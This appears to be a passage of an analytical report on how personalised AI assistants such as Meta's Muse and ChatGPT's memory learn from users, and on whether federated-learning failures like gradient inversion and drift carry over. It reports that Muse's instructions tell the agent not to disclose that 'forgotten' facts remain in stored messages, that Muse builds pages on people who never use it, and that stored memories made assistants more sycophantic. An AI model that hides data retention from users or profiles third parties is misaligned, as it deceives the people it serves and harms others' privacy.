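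It is unclear from these descriptions whether the learning changes any parameters. Voorhees (2026) writes in *OpenAI's Dots* that each user can have only one dot, and that OpenAI would defend this by saying that Astra is a strong general-purpose model. This suggests one shared model with each user's information stored separately, but a shared model with a small adapter for each user would fit the description just as well.

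### Muse and its shared lessons

Meta's personal agent Muse, also launched in September 2026, runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud. This simulated computer is reserved for one user and holds both the agent and the user's data (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*).

Users can open Muse's internal instructions, which show how its memory works. According to TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), Muse updates its pages about the user every hour and analyses the day's conversations every night. The pages also cover people the user mentions, whether or not they use Muse, and record how people met, what they disagree about, and goals the user has never stated. Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes the agent as "getting sharper along the way", which could mean better notes, new parameters or both.

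The instructions also direct agents to share what they learn, such as when reminders are most persuasive. Each agent removes names and other identifying details before sharing a lesson. A Meta spokesperson told TIME that the company uses the lessons to improve the product as a whole, and that agents don't pass them directly to one another. The spokesperson didn't say whether the lessons change the model's parameters or only the instructions that every agent reads.

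Muse is similar to federated learning, but its updates are written in words. Each agent learns from one person's data and sends a short update to a central operator, which uses it to improve a shared product. Anyone who receives an update can read it directly, without having to invert it. If Ana's agent reported that a nurse who had moved from Lisbon to Berlin ignored reminders before noon, her former colleagues could recognise her without seeing her name. Secure aggregation and added noise protect numerical updates whatever they contain, whereas Muse's protection depends on the agent recognising which details identify someone.

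### Apple's and Google's features on the device

Apple's phones train a few small models for each phone's user, such as the keyboard model, but Apple's adapters for large language models are built for particular features rather than users. Apple also uses federated analytics, in which phones compute statistics and the company sees only the combined results. Daly and colleagues mention that Apple Photos identifies iconic scenes this way.

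In October 2026, Google announced AISeal, an enclave for AI on Android phones. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes a protected virtual machine that a layer of software beneath Android keeps separate from the rest of the phone. Google designed it so that an attacker who took over Android still couldn't read the personal data inside.

Databases of personal information, agents, and in future the AI models that run on the phone can all share this vault. An agent could look up Ana's appointments and summarise her day inside the vault, and only the summary would leave it. None of these services trains a model, so AISeal currently protects a memory store. The vault makes the store much harder to steal from, but it doesn't prevent an agent from including Ana's medical appointment in a summary meant for a colleague, because the vault is supposed to let summaries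 out.

The two designs with personal adapters seem to exist mainly in research so far. One example is the Microsoft system that keeps each user's adapter in a deletable folder. These designs are a plausible next step for agents. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) already lists fine-tuned LoRA adapters as one kind of agent memory, alongside saved records of past interactions.

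### The conditions for each failure

Gradient inversion requires an update that comes from few examples and is visible to someone else. It doesn't apply to an assistant that changes no parameters, because such an assistant produces no gradients. A company that already has the conversation doesn't need to reconstruct it from gradients.

Client drift can occur only when several clients train separately for more than one step and a server averages the results. An adapter that learns from one person's data may overfit, but it can't have client drift because nothing is averaged.

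A model serves unusual users badly when the right answer to the same input varies from person to person and the model has no information about who is asking. A memory store can supply the missing information, such as the name of a user's sister. It helps much less if the model has trouble understanding the user's dialect, because a model can't learn a dialect from a few notes.

Behavioural drift can occur only when a model is adapted repeatedly, each version starts from the last, and there is no fixed reference to correct it against. The reference could be the original model, the user's original messages, or a set of test questions whose results the operator acts on.

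| Design | Gradient inversion | Client drift | Poor service to unusual users | Behavioural drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory store | No. It produces no gradients, but the text is readable | No. Nobody averages parameters | Less likely. Notes tell the model about the user, but one model interprets everyone's notes | Possible if the model rewrites its own notes |
| Personal adapter on the device | No, as long as the adapter stays there | No. Each adapter has one user | Less likely, though users with little data gain least | Yes, if each training session starts from the last adapter |
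| Personal adapter on a server | Unnecessary if the operator also has the training text | No, unless the operator averages adapters | Less likely, for the same reason as on the device | Yes, but the operator can test each version |
| Central training | Unnecessary. The operator has the conversations | No. Each step can use examples from many users | Yes. Everyone gets the same parameters | Possible between releases, but the operator can compare them |
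| Federated training | Yes, if the operator can see individual updates | Yes, if clients differ and take several local steps | Yes. Everyone gets the same parameters | Possible over many rounds, and the operator can't read users' conversations |

The "unnecessary" cells don't mean that those designs are more private. A federated operator would have to reconstruct Ana's messages, while an operator that trains on her conversations already has them. A centrally trained model could also memorise a secret from one person's conversation and repeat it in a reply to someone else.

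### The argument for transfer

Someone who expects assistants to repeat the failures of federated learning could argue as follows:

1. Assistants adapt to their users by learning from private data.
2. Federated learning followed by personalisation also learns from private data, and it has the four failures in the table.
3. These failures come from learning from private data, whatever method a company uses.
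4. Assistants that learn from private data will therefore have the same failures.

Premise 1 is true if writing notes counts as learning. CDT's *How Advanced AI Systems Are Personalized* (2025) points out that developers increasingly argue that personalisation makes assistants more helpful and appealing, which gives them a reason to go beyond notes. The evidence for premise 2 is good, although researchers have demonstrated gradient inversion in simulations, not in products.

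Premise 3 is too broad. Client drift comes from averaging models that clients trained separately, so a company that doesn't average them doesn't have the problem. Gradient inversion comes from sending updates. The other two failures are more general. Any single model has difficulty serving people who want opposite answers, and a system that keeps revising itself can drift whether it revises numbers or sentences. The argument works if premise 3 is changed to "a failure carries over wherever its conditions hold."

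Even then, the argument covers only failures that federated learning already has. A federated keyboard doesn't write a readable page about Ana's sister, but Muse might if Ana talks about her. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* warns that AI tools would generate new datasets about people, which would create new risks.

### Assistants that adapt through text

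The most direct objection to applying federated learning research to current assistants is that the research is about parameters, whereas these assistants appear to adapt through text. If so, gradient inversion, client drift and memorisation in a personal adapter don't apply to them.

This is a good objection to most of the technical results, but changing the text given to a model can also change its behaviour. In experiments, harmless memories led assistants to answer harmful requests more often, and short profiles made several models more sycophantic, without any training.

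The word "appear" also matters because users can't tell from the way a dot behaves how it learns continuously from feedback. It could be saving notes, or OpenAI could be using the feedback to train a model. If OpenAI or Meta began training an adapter for each user, the product might look the same, but a different row of the table would describe its risks.

### Pretrained models that need less from each user

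A small keyboard model has to learn much of the language from its users. A large pretrained model can already write an insurance letter in German, and to write one for Ana it only needs to learn a few things about her. One research system replaced a private adapter with eight numbers, though it also used the user's history.

Learning less from each user should reduce client drift and overfitting, because both get worse with long training on narrow data. It helps privacy less, because gradient inversion is easiest when an update comes from few examples, and the most sensitive facts are often short. "Ana is seeing a divorce lawyer" takes roughly eight tokens, so the couple of thousand tokens in ChatGPT's original memory could have held about 250 facts of that length.

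Some products may also need more private data than this objection assumes. Daly and colleagues (2024) cite early keyboard experiments in which large models, used in the ways then common, could not match private training on what users typed. Much better models may have closed the gap since then.

### Operators that can read conversations

A company that stores conversations can look at the messages its model got wrong, which a federated operator can't do. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations* reports one company doing so. People who read conversations can find failures that nobody thought to test for, but this means letting strangers read private conversations.

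Reading a conversation doesn't always reveal a failure of personalisation. Suppose the assistant recommends marzipan to Ana because its notes no longer mention her nut allergy. A contractor reviewing the reply would need her older conversations or an earlier version of the notes to notice the mistake.

Companies are also building systems that prevent them from reading users' data. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes servers that run Gemini models on sensitive data, such as the contents of a user's screen, and discard it when the session ends. Google designed the system so that its administrators can't read the data, even in an emergency, and the company sees only anonymous statistics. At the first release, an outside auditor had reviewed the design, but Google had not yet carried out its plan to let independent experts inspect the evidence of which software the servers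 run. Meta plans an encryption option that would prevent it from reading Muse's data, though TIME reported in October 2026 that this wasn't yet available.

These systems give users more privacy, but their operators can see about as little user data as the operator of a federated system. How hard it is to find failures therefore depends on who can see the data, and failures can also be hard to find in an assistant that uses no federated training.

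### A personal adapter backed up to the cloud

Suppose Ana's phone trains a LoRA adapter on her messages every night and backs it up. The training happens on the device, but the company has a copy of each version.

The company can subtract Monday's adapter from Tuesday's. The result is the parameter change from local training, which is what a federated client sends to the server. It comes from one person and perhaps 200 tokens of text. The backup therefore meets the conditions for gradient inversion, even though the phone has never taken part in federated training.

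The attack would still be hard. At rank 8, the change in each layer's A matrix gives the company at most eight mixtures of tokens, far too few for a span check on 200 tokens. Many optimisers also rescale each parameter separately, which distorts the mixtures. A bottleneck adapter, which can be hundreds of units wide, might reveal much more.

But the company has the base model, so it can use an easier method, membership inference, to test whether Ana wrote a particular email. If it repeats the test on each night's backup, it might also find out when she wrote it.

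Client drift doesn't arise, because nobody averages Ana's adapter with anyone else's. Behavioural drift can still occur, but backups make it easier to repair. If Tuesday's training damages the adapter, the phone can restore Monday's version. However, if Ana deletes a message and her phone trains a new adapter without it, last month's backup may still contain what the old adapter learned from it.

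The phone can solve most of the privacy problem by encrypting each backup with a key that only Ana's devices hold. This isn't enough if the company also runs the adapter on its own servers, because a server has to decrypt the adapter to use it. An enclave could protect the adapter during use, but Forough and colleagues warn that protecting one component doesn't protect the rest, and that enclaves often cover external storage only partly or not at all.

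A system that discards everything after each session, as Google's does, could not keep the adapter, so the phone would have to send it again each time. For the rank-16 adapter with 40 million parameters, the phone would send about 80 MB per session at two bytes per parameter.

### A memory that the model rewrites

An agent that rewrites its own notes can drift without any training, since the notes affect every later reply. "Allergic to walnuts" might become "allergic to nuts", then "avoids nuts", and finally "prefers desserts without nuts". Each change is small, but the last version no longer shows that nuts are dangerous to the user.

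Suppose the agent rewrites all its notes every night, and each rewrite has a 0.1% chance of distorting any given fact. If it always starts from the previous notes and never repairs a mistake, the share of distorted facts after T nights is

1 − 0.999^T

Now suppose that after each rewrite the agent also checks a random 5% of the facts against Ana's original messages and corrects any errors. The distorted share e then settles where

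e = 0.95 × [e + 0.001 × (1 − e)]

which gives about 1.9%. A third agent ignores its old notes and writes new ones from the original messages every night, with the same chance of error.

| Nights | Rewriting the previous notes | Rewriting and checking 5% | Starting from the original messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| 365 | 31% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 1,095 | 67% | 1.9% | 0.1% |

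The error rate is invented, but even occasional checks keep the errors from building up. More frequent rewriting would make them build up faster, and an agent that rewrote everything hourly would distort 31% of the facts in about 15 days. Muse updates its pages hourly, but TIME doesn't report how much of a page each update rewrites.

ChatGPT's background process uses past conversations, which could provide the necessary reference. OpenAI doesn't disclose whether each update starts from those conversations or from the previous memory. OpenAI's tests measure whether ChatGPT recalls useful facts, follows preferences and accounts for the passage of time, but they don't track the same facts through many rewrites.

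One of OpenAI's examples shows how a rewrite meant to keep the memory accurate can go wrong. As time passes, the system changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". This prevents the assistant from recommending restaurants in Singapore after the user has gone home. But if the user cancelled the trip and never mentioned it, the new note is false, and its claim appears in no conversation.

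Past conversations are also a poor guide to preferences that the assistant has influenced. TIME found that Muse's instructions include an example note that a user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM. If the agent then sends nearly all its nudges after 10 PM, it will collect little evidence about other times. If Ana starts a job with early shifts, the agent's records will still consist mostly of late-night messages. Sending a few nudges at random times would help, just as a keyboard can learn from emails in which it made no suggestion.

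An agent could make its notes easier to check by attaching the date and original message to each one, and by marking whether the user stated each fact or the agent inferred it. Otherwise, an agent that reads "wants to leave her job" may not be able to tell whether Ana ever said so. Users who read the notes can also check them against what they know. Muse's users can open its files, though TIME doubts that most of them know this. ChatGPT's users can't check information that the app doesn't show them.

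Keeping the original messages makes the notes more reliable but forgetting harder. Asking Muse to forget a fact doesn't necessarily erase the message it came from, and the instructions that TIME reviewed tell the agent not to mention this. If the nightly analysis reread old messages, it could learn the fact again. *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026) reports the opposite problem in ChatGPT, where the memory summary can remain for 30 days after the user deletes a conversation. During that time, the assistant may still use a fact that it can no longer check.
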